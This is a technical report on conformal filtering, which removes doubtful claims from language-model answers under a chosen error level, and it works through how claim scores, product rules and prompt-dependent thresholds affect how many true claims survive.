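# Learning claim scores to keep more of a language model's answer at a fixed error level

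## Why does the claim score decide how much of an answer survives?

Conformal filtering is a statistical method that deletes doubtful statements from a language model's answer so that, with a probability the user chooses in advance, no false statement remains. It belongs to conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use labelled examples to attach an error guarantee to the output of any predictive model. Language models tend to mix true and false statements in the same paragraph, and a filter that picks out the false ones leaves a shorter answer that a reader can rely on. But a filter can also satisfy the guarantee by deleting so many true statements that little or nothing is left.

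The two filters differ in their claim score, a number attached to each statement that is meant to be high when the statement is likely to be true. The guarantee holds even if the score is bad, but how much of the answer survives depends almost entirely on how good the score is.

### From response to filtered response

Most later work builds on the filter from Mohri and Hashimoto's *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). The filter works on claims, which are self-contained statements extracted from a response that can each be judged true or false. To extract them, the method prompts a model (GPT-4 in the paper's experiments) to break the response into small, independent claims without adding anything.

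People then label every claim in a set of past responses. Mohri and Hashimoto did this for 50 prompts from each of three data sets: FActScore, which asks for biographies of named people; Natural Questions, which contains real Google queries; and MATH, which contains mathematics problems whose solution steps serve as claims. They labeled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They marked each claim as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted the first two as true.

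Every claim also gets a score. Unlike a label, a score needs no human judge, so the system can compute it for a response that nobody has checked. Mohri and Hashimoto tested two main scoring methods. The first prompts GPT-4 to rate its confidence in the claim. The second, frequency scoring, samples five more responses to the same prompt and uses GPT-4 to classify each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it. As baselines, they also scored claims at random and by order of appearance.

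The labelled responses form the calibration set, which fixes the threshold, the score below which the filter removes a claim. Each calibration response has a conformity score, the lowest threshold at which all its surviving claims are true. The chosen error level α is the permitted probability that a filtered response still contains a falsehood. The n conformity scores are sorted from smallest to largest, and the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ becomes the threshold for every new response. The brackets mean rounding up. After filtering, a model merges the remaining claims into prose.

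One of the MATH problems was to compute i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵. GPT-4 got the middle term wrong and answered 3i. At α = 0.1, the filter removed the wrong step and the wrong total, leaving a correct partial solution with one term still to work out. At α = 0.2, the filter removed every claim from GPT-4's biography of Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the user instead got a sentence expressing uncertainty and recommending a search engine.

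### Why any fixed score is valid

Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem states that

P(no retained claim is false) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the n calibration responses and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from an unchanging stream of prompts satisfy this assumption. If the designer fixes the claim score before calibration, the same function turns every response into a conformity score, so the new response's conformity score is equally likely to have any of the n+1 ranks. The probability that it is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score is k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α when k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Whenever the new score is at or below that calibration score, the filter removes every false claim.

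That argument doesn't depend on the quality of the score, so it holds even if the scores are random numbers. The theorem also implies that when no two conformity scores tie, coverage (the share of filtered responses free of falsehoods) exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1) on average. Good and bad scores therefore give nearly the same coverage, and anyone comparing them has to look at retention, the share of claims that survive.

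The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over prompts and over draws of the calibration set. Mohri and Hashimoto split each set of 50 responses in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. Average coverage tracked the target closely, but coverage on single splits varied with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Some of that variation must come from measuring coverage on only 25 held-out responses. The rest is a real risk for anyone who calibrates once on a small set and then uses the same threshold for months. A filter that meets its target on average over prompts may also miss it for one kind of user or topic.

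The guarantee that any score is valid assumes that new responses are exchangeable with those in the calibration set, and this assumption can also fail. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated filters on Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 output and applied them to text from small open models. Coverage could fall below the target, and on MATH the drop was large. Coverage also fell sharply when they replaced some of the true claims in the test responses with plausible machine-written falsehoods.

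### The highest-scoring falsehood

As the threshold for a single response is lowered from the top of the scale, claims enter one by one, highest score first. The response stays acceptable until the first false claim enters. So under the "no false claim" criterion, the conformity score is the score of the response's highest-scoring false claim. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) defines it this way directly, with a value of −∞ for a response that contains no false claims.

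A response's conformity score depends on its highest-scored false claim, not on how many false claims it contains. A response with a dozen false claims, all scored at 0.3 or lower, has a lower conformity score than a response with a single false claim scored at 0.9. Responses of the second kind raise the threshold.

Suppose the highest-scoring false claims in nine calibration responses have scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.90. At α = 0.2, the rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.85. A new response has five claims, with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. Chen and colleagues keep only claims that score strictly above the threshold, so one claim stays. The other four may all be true, but they are removed because two unrelated calibration responses contained false claims with high scores.

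Now suppose a better scoring method lowers the scores of those two falsehoods from 0.85 and 0.90 to 0.10 and 0.15 and leaves all other scores the same. The sorted list becomes 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60. The eighth value is now 0.55, so the new response keeps four claims instead of one, even though the error level and the new response's claims and scores are unchanged.

The effect of a better score depends on which falsehoods it corrects. Pushing the seven lower falsehoods to zero while leaving the two high ones in place would make the score far more accurate on average, but the filter would keep no more claims, because the eighth value would still be 0.85. Correcting just one of the two high falsehoods lowers the threshold to 0.60, and the new response keeps three claims instead of one. With nine responses and α = 0.2, the threshold can stay low with one badly misjudged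 response in the calibration set, but not with two. At any α below 0.1, the required rank is ten and there are only nine values, so Rehman and Yeh set the threshold to infinity and the filter deletes everything, whatever the score.

A score can also help by rating true claims higher, so that more of them clear the threshold. Applying the same increasing function to every score does not change which claims survive, because the threshold moves with the scores. Only the order of the claims matters, and it has to be right across responses as well as within each one, because the same threshold applies to all of them. When Mohri and Hashimoto replaced each score with its rank within its own response, the share of claims removed varied less between responses but was higher on average.

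Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, treat this dependence on one extreme claim as the main defect of the standard filter. They argue that a mistake about a single claim becomes a mistake about the whole response, and that calibration compensates with a cautious threshold that deletes true claims. The worked example supports their argument, but the problem comes partly from the user's requirement that no false claim survive, which makes the filter depend on the worst one.

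Allowing some false claims to remain changes how the threshold is set. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) allowed up to three false claims per response in an experiment on short biographies, so the threshold depended on the fourth-highest score among the false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto tried guaranteeing only that a fixed fraction of the retained claims be true, and judged the gains small. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) controlled the average share of false claims among those kept. This requires a different calibration procedure, because raising the threshold can remove a true claim and so increase that share. Most work on claim scores has used the stricter requirement that no false claims remain.

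### Three ways to keep more

The claim score is one of three things a designer can change, and Cherian and colleagues work on all three. Each change has different drawbacks, so it helps to consider them separately.

The threshold can depend on the prompt. Suppose the two high-scoring falsehoods in the example both came from biographies of obscure people. A separate threshold for everyone else would use the seven remaining responses, where the rank is ⌈8 × 0.8⌉ = 7 and the threshold is 0.60, so a response about a well-known person would keep three claims. Responses about obscure people would lose every claim, because their threshold would require the third-ranked value and that group has only two calibration responses. Methods with conditional guarantees, which hold within chosen groups of prompts as well as on average, have to balance keeping more claims in some groups against losing more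 in others.

The designer can also accept a weaker guarantee by raising α. With the original score, the threshold is 0.60 at α = 0.3 and 0.55 at α = 0.4. Level-adaptive methods choose α separately for each prompt.

| Claim score | α | Rank among nine | Threshold | Claims kept out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 8 | 0.85 | 1 |
| One high falsehood corrected | 0.2 | 8 | 0.60 | 3 |
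| Both high falsehoods corrected | 0.2 | 8 | 0.55 | 4 |
| Original | 0.3 | 7 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Original | 0.4 | 6 | 0.55 | 4 |

With the original score, the designer can keep four claims only by lowering the guarantee from 80% to 60%, while the better score keeps the same four at 80%. This is a reason to improve the score before adjusting the threshold or the level. A prompt-dependent threshold shifts deletions from some prompts to others, and a lower level reduces reliability, but a better score can bring back true claims without doing either. A better score usually requires more labelled data or more computation for each claim, and nobody has access to the ideal score, which is the true probability that a claim is correct.

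### How much the filters delete

Mohri and Hashimoto's results, from GPT-4 around the start of 2024, looked encouraging. On FActScore, only about a quarter of the unfiltered biographies were free of falsehoods. Frequency scoring raised that to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. Most biographies lost about half their content, rather than a few losing all of it. On Natural Questions, the filter raised coverage by about 15 percentage points by removing roughly a quarter of the claims. On MATH, it achieved a similar gain by removing about a tenth.

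The last two figures are favorable partly because about three-quarters of GPT-4's responses on those data sets contained no false claims to begin with. Most conformity scores were therefore at the bottom of the scale, and only the worst quarter of responses could raise the threshold. Each of the three figures comes from 50 prompts.

Fewer claims survived in larger tests. Cherian and colleagues ran the frequency score on several thousand medical questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo, with α = 0.1, and on average 24% of all claims survived. They noted that the scores in use correlate only weakly with the truth. Noh and colleagues ran Mohri and Hashimoto's method on the same medical benchmark and reported that it kept 6% of claims at a target of 80%, 2% at 90% and 1% at 95%. The two experiments differ in more than one respect. For example, Cherian and colleagues let the threshold vary with the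 prompt, while Noh and colleagues' baseline used one threshold throughout. Because the results are so far apart, neither should be treated as the retention rate of conformal filtering in general.

The problem persists with newer models. Chen and colleagues compared scores from prompted language models with scores from small models trained to judge whether a text supports a statement. Few true claims survived at strict targets under any of these scores. Rehman and Yeh filtered the output of GPT-6 Luna and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, both of which could search Wikipedia before responding. Their score measured how closely a claim matched the retrieved passages. At a 95% target, the filter kept between 11% and 43% of claims, depending on the model and the data set, and between 17% and 60% of responses kept at least one claim.

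Part of the reason is that they calibrated on 30 responses at a time. At 95%, the rank is ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, so the threshold was the highest score of any false claim in the calibration set. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, 65% of the unfiltered responses contained only supported claims. After filtering, 17% of questions still had a non-blank response, and 89% of those responses were fully supported. That is less than 95% because the guarantee also counts blank responses as successes, since they contain no false claims.

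## Which score would keep the most claims?

Noh and colleagues answer with the true probability that a claim is correct, which they call the oracle score and define as

p*(P, c) = P(y = 1 | P, c),

where P is the prompt, c is the claim, and y is the claim's label, 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. In statistics, an oracle is an imaginary procedure that knows the distribution behind the data. Nobody can run one, but it gives designers a standard for real scores, and it suggests how a filter should use them.

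The value of p* depends on what counts as known. Someone who knew every fact would give each claim a probability of either 1 or 0, so the claim that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw would get 1. A practical score uses less information, perhaps only the number of resampled answers that agree with the claim. The best such score is the share of true claims among all claims with the same evidence. For example, if 97% of the claims supported by four out of five resampled answers are true, each of those claims should score 0.97.

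### Exchanging one claim for another

Suppose the labels are independent given the prompt and the claims, so that learning that one claim is true tells you nothing about the others. The probability that a set S of retained claims contains no falsehood is then a product:

P(every claim in S is true) = ∏ p*(c), taken over the claims c in S.

Suppose S, a set of k retained claims, includes a claim a and leaves out a claim b that is more likely to be true. Replacing a with b multiplies the product by p*(b)/p*(a), which is greater than 1. (If p*(a) is 0, the product was already 0 and cannot fall.) Repeating this exchange until no such pair remains leaves S with the k most probable claims, so no other set of k claims is more likely to contain only true claims.

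So if any set of k claims reaches the target, the k most probable claims reach it too. A response with 20 claims has over a million possible subsets, but the filter only has to sort the claims by p* and pick a cutoff.

### The oracle's filter

In Noh and colleagues' oracle rule, the filter goes down the sorted list for as long as the product of the probabilities stays at or above the target. Write Π_k for the product of the k highest probabilities, τ for the target 1−α, and K for the largest k at which Π_k ≥ τ. The filter keeps the first K claims. Their joint probability is usually a little above the target, so the filter also keeps the next claim with probability

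γ = (Π_K − τ) / (Π_K − Π_{K+1}).

For example, four claims might have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60, with a target of 0.90. The running products are 0.990, 0.960, 0.864 and 0.519. The filter keeps the first two claims. The third would bring the product below 0.90, so the filter keeps it with probability (0.9603 − 0.9)/(0.9603 − 0.8643) = 0.628. Coverage is then 0.628 × 0.8643 + 0.372 × 0.9603, which is exactly 0.90, and the filter keeps 2.63 claims on average.

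The level is exact only on average over the random draw. About 63% of the time, the user gets three claims with a joint probability of 0.864, which is below the target. The draw can also add a claim that is probably false. On their conference poster, Noh and colleagues use claims with probabilities of 1.0, 0.98, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.1, and keep the first three, whose probabilities multiply to 0.931. With the random draw, the filter would also keep the claim at 0.4 in about one of every 18 responses. A designer who wants every answer to meet the level can leave out the draw and accept slightly shorter answers.

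Unlike the product rule, a single cutoff on p* ignores how many claims a response contains. With a cutoff of 0.95, a response with ten claims at 0.97 keeps all ten, although the probability that they are all true is only 0.97¹⁰ = 0.737. A response with a single claim at 0.94 loses that claim, even though it would meet a target of 0.90 on its own. The product rule keeps the single claim, and it keeps three or sometimes four claims from the longer response.

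### A gamble that keeps more

Noh and colleagues state that randomising at the boundary gives exact coverage and maximises the expected share of claims retained. It does not always maximise that share. The counterexample below is this report's own calculation.

If a response has ten claims, each with a 0.5 probability of being true, and the coverage target is 0.90, always keeping even one claim would miss the target. The oracle rule therefore starts from an empty answer and keeps one claim with probability (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, for an average of 0.2 claims. A cruder rule keeps all ten claims with probability 0.1 and otherwise deletes them all. It keeps 1.0 claim on average, five times as many as the oracle rule. The ten claims are all true with a probability of about 0.001, so nearly every answer that isn't blank contains a falsehood, but coverage is still 0.90 because blank answers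 contain none.

Nobody would want to use such a filter. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) mentions the same loophole: a filter can trivially meet a conformal guarantee by removing all of an answer's claims with a suitably calibrated probability. The loophole matters for the theory because it means coverage and expected retention alone don't single out the oracle rule as the best.

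The gamble works because adding the k-th claim lowers the joint probability by Π_{k−1}(1 − p_k), which can shrink as the answer gets longer. With ten claims at 0.5, the first lowers it by 0.5, the second by 0.25 and the tenth by about 0.001. Once an answer probably contains a falsehood, more claims barely lower the joint probability, so maximising retention means using the whole error allowance on a few long answers. Boundary randomisation is best when each claim lowers the joint probability by at least as much as the one before it. This condition holds in the four-claim example, where the reductions are 0.010, 0.030, 0.096 and 0.346. It fails whenever several claims have the same probability, even a high one.

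| Probabilities of the claims (target 0.90) | Claims kept without randomising | Average with boundary randomisation | Average with all-or-nothing gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.60 | 2 | 2.63 | 0.83 |
| Ten at 0.97 | 3 | 3.46 | 3.81 |
| Ten at 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Noh and colleagues were inspired by a rule for classification, where the optimality claim is correct. In *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) considered a classifier that outputs a set of candidate labels, exactly one of which is right. The probability that the set contains the right label is the sum of the labels' probabilities. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, each label adds less coverage than the one before it, so there is never a reason to output a very large set some of the time. At a target of 0.5, their oracle outputs the most likely label five times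 out of six and an empty set otherwise. The proof that randomising at the boundary gives the smallest sets relies on adding the labels' probabilities, so it does not apply to claims, whose probabilities are multiplied.

Three weaker versions of the claim still hold. Under the independence assumption, ranking by p* within a response is optimal even for rules that gamble, because replacing any retained set with the same number of top-ranked claims never lowers coverage. If every retained set must reach the target on its own, without randomising, no rule can keep more claims than the longest list whose product of p* values is at least the target. The random draw at the boundary is also the best choice among rules that mix only two neighbouring lengths.

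### What a guarantee on average permits

The gamble trades blank answers against risky ones for the same prompt. A marginal guarantee allows the same trade between different prompts, without a random draw. Suppose each response has ten claims, and each claim is true with probability 0.98 in half of the responses and 0.5 in the rest. A filter could keep every claim in the better half and blank the other responses. The better responses are free of falsehoods with probability 0.817 and the blank ones always are, so average coverage is 0.909. This filter keeps five claims per response on average, compared with about 2.7 for the oracle rule, which holds each response to 0.90 separately. But users who get an answer from this filter face an 18% chance of a falsehood.

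Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, derived the best score for the related problem of deciding whether to trust a model's whole output or withhold it. Their marginal criterion limits the expected loss from released outputs, counting withheld outputs as zero. With unlimited calibration data, and under regularity conditions, the best score ranks cases by expected loss divided by expected reward. If the loss is 1 for an answer with any falsehood and the reward is the number of claims, the response with ten claims at 0.97 has a ratio of 0.263/10 = 0.026, and the lone claim at 0.94 has a ratio of 0.06. Under the marginal criterion, the long answer is therefore the better one to release, although it is more than four times as likely to contain a falsehood. Bai and Jin note that such a criterion can allow a few comparatively risky cases, and they offer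 a second that limits the average loss per released case.

For classification under a marginal guarantee, a simpler rule is best. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, proved that using the same cutoff on the true probability for every input gives the smallest sets on average. Their proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows how to make a hypothesis test as powerful as possible at a fixed error rate. The same reasoning would justify a single cutoff for claims if the filter only had to limit the average number of false claims, since each claim would add 1 − p* to that average regardless of the other claims in the answer. Under the stricter requirement that no false claim survive, the amount a claim adds to the probability of error depends on the claims already in the answer, so a single cutoff is not optimal in general.

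The single cutoff also has drawbacks in classification. Sadinle and colleagues show that it can produce empty sets, and that it can leave a rare class with very low coverage when a common class makes up 95% of the data. Romano and colleagues compared the single cutoff with their cumulative rule in a simulation with ten classes, giving both the true probabilities. The cumulative rule produced slightly larger sets but met the 90% target even on the worst-served part of the data, where the single cutoff fell well below it. *Set-valued classification* (2021), a review of this literature, sorts the optimal rules by whether they control size and error for each input or only on average. Whether a score is optimal also depends on which kind of control is required.

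Calibration shifts error between prompts even when the filter uses the product rule and the true probabilities. At a target of 0.90, a response whose claims have a joint probability of 0.96 keeps them all, and its coverage stays at 0.96 because there are no more claims to add. Suppose half of all responses contained only certain claims, and the other half were doubtful enough to use their whole error allowance. Calibration to 90% would then set the threshold for every response at 0.80, giving the certain half 100% coverage and the doubtful half 80%. This conflicts with Noh and colleagues' Lemma 2, which states that each response's conformity score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the oracle. That would put the calibrated threshold at 1−α, or 0.90 here.

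### When the ranking is enough

A real filter has to estimate p*. Noh and colleagues' method, MACI (multi-LLM adaptive conformal inference), gets its estimates from several language models, multiplies them down the sorted list, and uses labelled responses to find the threshold for the product. The guarantee holds even if the product isn't a true joint probability. If the product is generally too high, calibration raises the threshold to compensate.

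Ignoring the random draw, a response's conformity score under this rule is the product of the claim scores from the top of the list through the first false claim. Suppose a false claim scores 0.90 and three true claims above it score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.92. The conformity score is 0.90 under a single cutoff and 0.779 under the product rule. The claims ranked above the false one now affect the result, which is Noh and colleagues' argument for the rule. But the multiplication still stops at the highest-scoring false claim, so a badly misjudged claim can still raise the threshold for every response.

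A single cutoff depends only on how the scores rank the claims, while a product rule also depends on the scores' values. Suppose response A has ten claims at 0.97, response B has one claim at 0.80, and the threshold is 0.78. The filter keeps eight claims from A, whose scores multiply to 0.784, and the single claim from B. If an overconfident model gives A's claims 0.999 instead of 0.97, the ranking is the same, but the product for all ten is 0.990 and the filter keeps them all. If enough false claims get inflated scores, calibration raises the threshold past 0.80, and B loses its only claim.

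Raising every score to the same power raises every product to that power too, so calibration can undo the change, apart from a small effect on the random draw. Other distortions of the scores change how the filter treats long responses compared with short ones, and a single threshold can't undo that. Product rules therefore need scores close to real probabilities, up to a common power, whereas a single cutoff only needs scores in the right order.

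In return, accurate values make responses easier to compare. Romano and colleagues showed that their randomised cumulative scores, when computed from the true class probabilities, have the same uniform distribution for every input. *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026) notes that this does not hold in general for the plain score of one minus the probability. So a single threshold can give the same coverage for easy and hard inputs with cumulative scores, but usually not with plain scores.

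To test how much the product itself contributes, Noh and colleagues compared it on medical questions with two other ways of combining the scores, based on their average and on a power mean, which gives more weight to high values. They grouped responses by their risk of containing false claims. At an 80% target, the product kept 78%, 70% and 64% of claims in the low-, medium- and high-risk groups. The average kept 75%, 70% and 60%, and the power mean kept 67%, 66% and 54%. The product's advantage over the average is real in the high-risk group, where both had 80% coverage. In the low-risk group, the product had 79% coverage and the average had 81%, which may explain part of the three-point gap.

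These experiments also may not have used the oracle's rule. The paper's appendix describes code that starts with the lowest-scoring claims and multiplies 1 − p instead of p. If p is the probability that a claim is true, as in the rest of the paper, that product estimates the chance that all those claims are false. The appendix presents the change as a move to logarithms for numerical stability. Logarithms preserve the order of the products, but replacing p with 1 − p can change it. The passage may instead use p for the probability that a claim is false. The coverage guarantee holds either way, provided that a stricter threshold never adds claims. But if the code computed something other than the product rule, the retention figures are weaker evidence for that rule.

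### From a better estimate to more claims

Noh and colleagues' Theorem 3 connects the accuracy of a score to retention. Let R(p, τ) be the probability that a claim survives when the filter uses score p and threshold τ, and let p̂ be an estimate of p*. The theorem bounds the retention gap, Δ = |R(p̂, τ) − R(p*, τ)|. It requires a margin condition, which limits how many claims have true probabilities close to the threshold:

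P(|p* − τ| ≤ ε) ≤ Cε^β for every ε > 0.

A larger β means that fewer claims are near the threshold. Under this condition,

Δ ≤ E[(p̂ − p*)²]/ε² + Cε^β,

and choosing the best ε gives a bound proportional to E[(p̂ − p*)²] raised to the power β/(β+2).

The proof uses the fact that the two scores can disagree about a claim only if p* is within ε of the threshold or the estimate is off by more than ε. The margin condition limits how often p* is that close to the threshold. Markov's inequality, which uses the average of a nonnegative quantity to bound how often it is large, limits how often the estimate is off by that much.

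The bound is loose. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the condition holds with C = 2 and β = 1, and the bound is three times the cube root of the mean squared error. A typical error of 0.1 per claim allows a gap of up to 65 percentage points, and a typical error of 0.01 still allows up to 14. Because Δ is an absolute difference, it also counts cases where the worse score keeps more claims than the oracle.

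A more serious limit is that the theorem compares the two scores at the same threshold, whereas a conformal filter calibrates a separate threshold for each. Halving every oracle score would create a large mean squared error and delete most claims at a fixed cutoff, but after calibration a filter with a single cutoff would keep the same claims as before.

A small mean squared error can also reduce retention far more than the theorem suggests. Suppose there are 100 calibration responses with ten claims each. The verifier (the model that scores the claims) gives 1 to every true claim and 0 to every false one, except for one false claim in each of 15 responses, which it scores at 1. The mean squared error is 15/1,000 = 0.015. At a fixed cutoff of 0.5, retention differs from the oracle's by only 1.5 percentage points. But at α = 0.1, calibration sets the threshold at the 91st smallest of the 100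 conformity scores, which is 1 because the top 15 are all 1. A filter that keeps only claims scoring above the threshold then deletes everything. Multiplying the scores doesn't help, because a false claim with a score of 1 leaves the product unchanged.

The theorem also does not directly cover products. Noh and colleagues state in their appendix that the proof covers a simplified filter, which keeps each claim whose own score reaches a fixed threshold, so the margin condition concerns the probabilities of single claims. In a product rule, small errors accumulate. Suppose ten claims each have a true probability of 0.97 and the verifier gives them 0.98. The error is only 0.01 per claim, and both values are well above a single-claim cutoff of 0.90. But at a product threshold of 0.90, ignoring the random draw, three claims pass under the true probabilities and five pass under the estimates. A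 theorem for the actual rule would need a condition on how close the cumulative products come to the threshold, and it would have to account for how the errors compound.

So the theorem supports the idea that better estimates bring a filter closer to the oracle, but it doesn't prove that a score with a lower mean squared error keeps more claims after calibration. In Noh and colleagues' experiments, scores with lower mean squared error did keep more claims. For classification, Romano and colleagues argue informally that the calibrated sets should likewise come close to the oracle's, given enough data and an estimator that converges to the true probabilities.

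### Claims that stand or fall together

The exchange argument, the product rule and the benchmark behind Theorem 3 all assume independent labels, but the labels of claims from the same response are often dependent. If a model has confused two people with the same name, it may get the birthplace, the employer and the prizes wrong. This kind of dependence comes from information missing from the score. If the score took the mix-up into account, it could be lower for each of the three claims separately.

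When claims tend to be true or false together, the product of their probabilities is too low. For two claims, the true joint probability equals the product plus the covariance of the two outcomes, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) notes in its analysis of systems with several components. If ten claims at 0.97 were always true or false together, their joint probability would be 0.97, not 0.737. A filter with a target of 0.90 could then keep all ten, while the product rule would keep three or four. The product can also be too high. Two incompatible birth years with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.45 have a product of 0.225, but they can't both be true. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) estimates confidence in a claim by multiplying the confidence in its parts, and treats the product as an approximation because dependence can make it too high or too low.

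Dependence between claims can also make the ranking wrong. Suppose claim A has a 0.90 probability of being true and is independent of the others, while claims B and C each have a probability of 0.85 and are always true or false together. Ranking by probability would keep A and either B or C, and the probability that both are true is 0.765. Keeping B and C would raise it to 0.85. Knowing every claim's own probability exactly is therefore not enough to choose the best two.

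Noh and colleagues looked for signs of this problem on their medical questions. Normally, the verifier models receive the prompt and one claim at a time. In a second version, they received the whole set of claims and could take the others into account when scoring each one. The two versions kept similar shares of claims:

| Target coverage | Risk group | Scored one at a time | Scored with the whole set |
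|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Low | 78% | 75% |
| 80% | Medium | 70% | 74% |
| 80% | High | 64% | 60% |
| 90% | Low | 52% | 52% |
| 90% | Medium | 46% | 47% |
| 90% | High | 41% | 38% |
| 95% | Low | 37% | 36% |
| 95% | Medium | 31% | 34% |
| 95% | High | 26% | 25% |

Coverage was within about one percentage point of the target in both versions. Noh and colleagues conclude that independence is a workable approximation that does not substantially reduce performance. The experiment suggests that showing these verifiers the other claims brings little benefit. It is weaker evidence about whether the claims are independent, since the verifiers may have failed to use the connections between them.

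The second version also still gives each claim a single number, which is not the one needed to calculate the joint probability exactly. The probability that all the claims in a list are true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second if the first is true, times the probability of the third if the first two are true, and so on. A verifier that sees all the claims at once can use their content, but it scores each claim without being told that the others are true. The difference is likely to matter most in mathematical reasoning, where a later step can depend entirely on an earlier one.

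## Can the threshold depend on the prompt without losing the guarantee?

The threshold can depend on the prompt, as long as the designer decides in advance which differences between prompts matter. No useful filter can guarantee the error level for every individual prompt, but a threshold that varies with chosen features of the prompt and response can guarantee it within chosen groups.

### What an average can hide

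*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how patients will respond to a drug. Predictions that are right 95% of the time on average could be wrong for every patient under 25, provided that group makes up no more than 5% of patients. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge the same weakness in their filter when the calibration set mixes several tasks or kinds of user.

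A claim filter can fail on topics where false claims get high scores. If a model repeats the same mistake in every resampled answer, that mistake gets a high frequency score and passes a threshold that mostly reflects other topics. On topics where the model's mistakes all score low, the threshold is stricter than necessary and removes true claims.

### Why no filter can cover every prompt

The obvious remedy is to require that

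P(no retained claim is false | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x,

where X stands for whatever the filter knows about the prompt. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result that rules this out for predictions of a number. If a method meets the requirement for every possible distribution of the data, its prediction intervals have infinite expected length at almost every x, except for values of x that recur with positive probability.

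Much the same argument applies to claims. If a prompt has never appeared in the calibration set, the labelled responses are consistent with every claim in its response being false. A filter that must be valid even in that case has to return a blank answer at least 1−α of the time. Since most prompts are new, the filter would blank most answers.

A weaker requirement is to cover every group that makes up at least a share δ of all prompts. Barber and colleagues show that an ordinary marginal method achieves this if it runs at error level αδ. If α and δ are both 0.1, that means 99% coverage overall, and few claims would survive. They also prove that, for prediction intervals, no method can do essentially better, so the designer has to name the groups.

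### Fitting a cutoff to features

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start from another way of writing the impossible requirement. Coverage is exactly 1−α at every x if and only if

E[f(X) · (1{no retained claim is false} − (1−α))] = 0

for every measurable function f, where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The function f acts as a set of weights on prompts. If f is 1 everywhere, the equation is the marginal guarantee. Gibbs and colleagues require the equation only for functions in a chosen function class F, which can be as small as the constants or much richer.

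Cherian and colleagues apply this to claims. They compute features Φ(X) from the prompt and response, without using labels. For their medical questions, the features were the lengths of the prompt and response, the mean and standard deviation of the claims' frequency scores, and the data set each question came from. The function class contains every weighted sum of the features, g(X) = Φ(X)ᵀβ, and each of these sums is also a possible cutoff. If the cutoff rises with the mean frequency score, for example, whether a claim is kept depends partly on the other claims in the response.

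The method chooses among the cutoffs by quantile regression, which fits a quantile of an outcome, here the conformity score S, instead of its average. The regression minimises the total pinball loss, which is (1−α)r when r = S − g(X) is positive and α|r| when r is negative. At α = 0.1, a conformity score above the cutoff therefore adds nine times as much loss as one the same distance below it, so the fitted cutoff is high enough that only about a tenth of the scores exceed it.

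Fitting this regression to the calibration set alone can give coverage well below the target, as Gibbs and colleagues found in simulations. They therefore include the new response in the fit. Its conformity score is unknown because nobody has labelled its claims, so for each hypothetical value S, the method fits a cutoff g_S to all n+1 points and checks whether S is at or below g_S. The threshold for the new response is the largest S that passes this check.

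That threshold can be slightly too strict, so Cherian and colleagues prefer a randomised version. The regression also produces a number η for each response, which is −α if the response's conformity score is below the fitted cutoff, 1−α if it is above, and between the two if it is equal to the cutoff. The method draws U uniformly between −α and 1−α and takes the largest S for which the new response's η is at most U.

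The proof starts from the minimum of the pinball loss, where the sum of η·f(X) over all n+1 responses is zero for every f in F. Because the responses are exchangeable, each term has the same expected value, so E[f(X)η] is zero for the new response. Given η, the chance that U is at least η is 1−α−η. Coverage weighted by f therefore differs from the target by −E[f(X)η], which is zero.

### From functions to groups

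Suppose each feature is an indicator that equals 1 for prompts in a group G and 0 for all others. The indicator is itself a function in F, so the equation holds with f = 1{X ∈ G}. Dividing by the probability of the group gives

P(no retained claim is false | X ∈ G) = 1 − α

for every group on the list. The groups may overlap, so a question can count as both medical and long. An older method, Mondrian conformal prediction, calibrates each group separately and does not allow overlaps. Noh and colleagues' MACI also sets thresholds by group.

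The first worked example, with α at 0.2, shows the effect. As before, the two highest of its nine conformity scores, 0.85 and 0.90, come from biographies of obscure people. The other seven come from biographies of well-known people, and the highest of these are 0.55 and 0.60. The new response has claims scored 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50.

| New response is about | Version | Threshold | Average claims kept | Coverage |
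|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known person | Not randomised | 0.60 | 3 | 87.5% |
| A well-known person | Randomised | 0.60 (40% of the time) or 0.55 | 3.6 | 80% |
| An obscure person | Not randomised | Infinite | 0 | 100% |
| An obscure person | Randomised | Infinite (40% of the time) or 0.90 | 0.6 | 80% |

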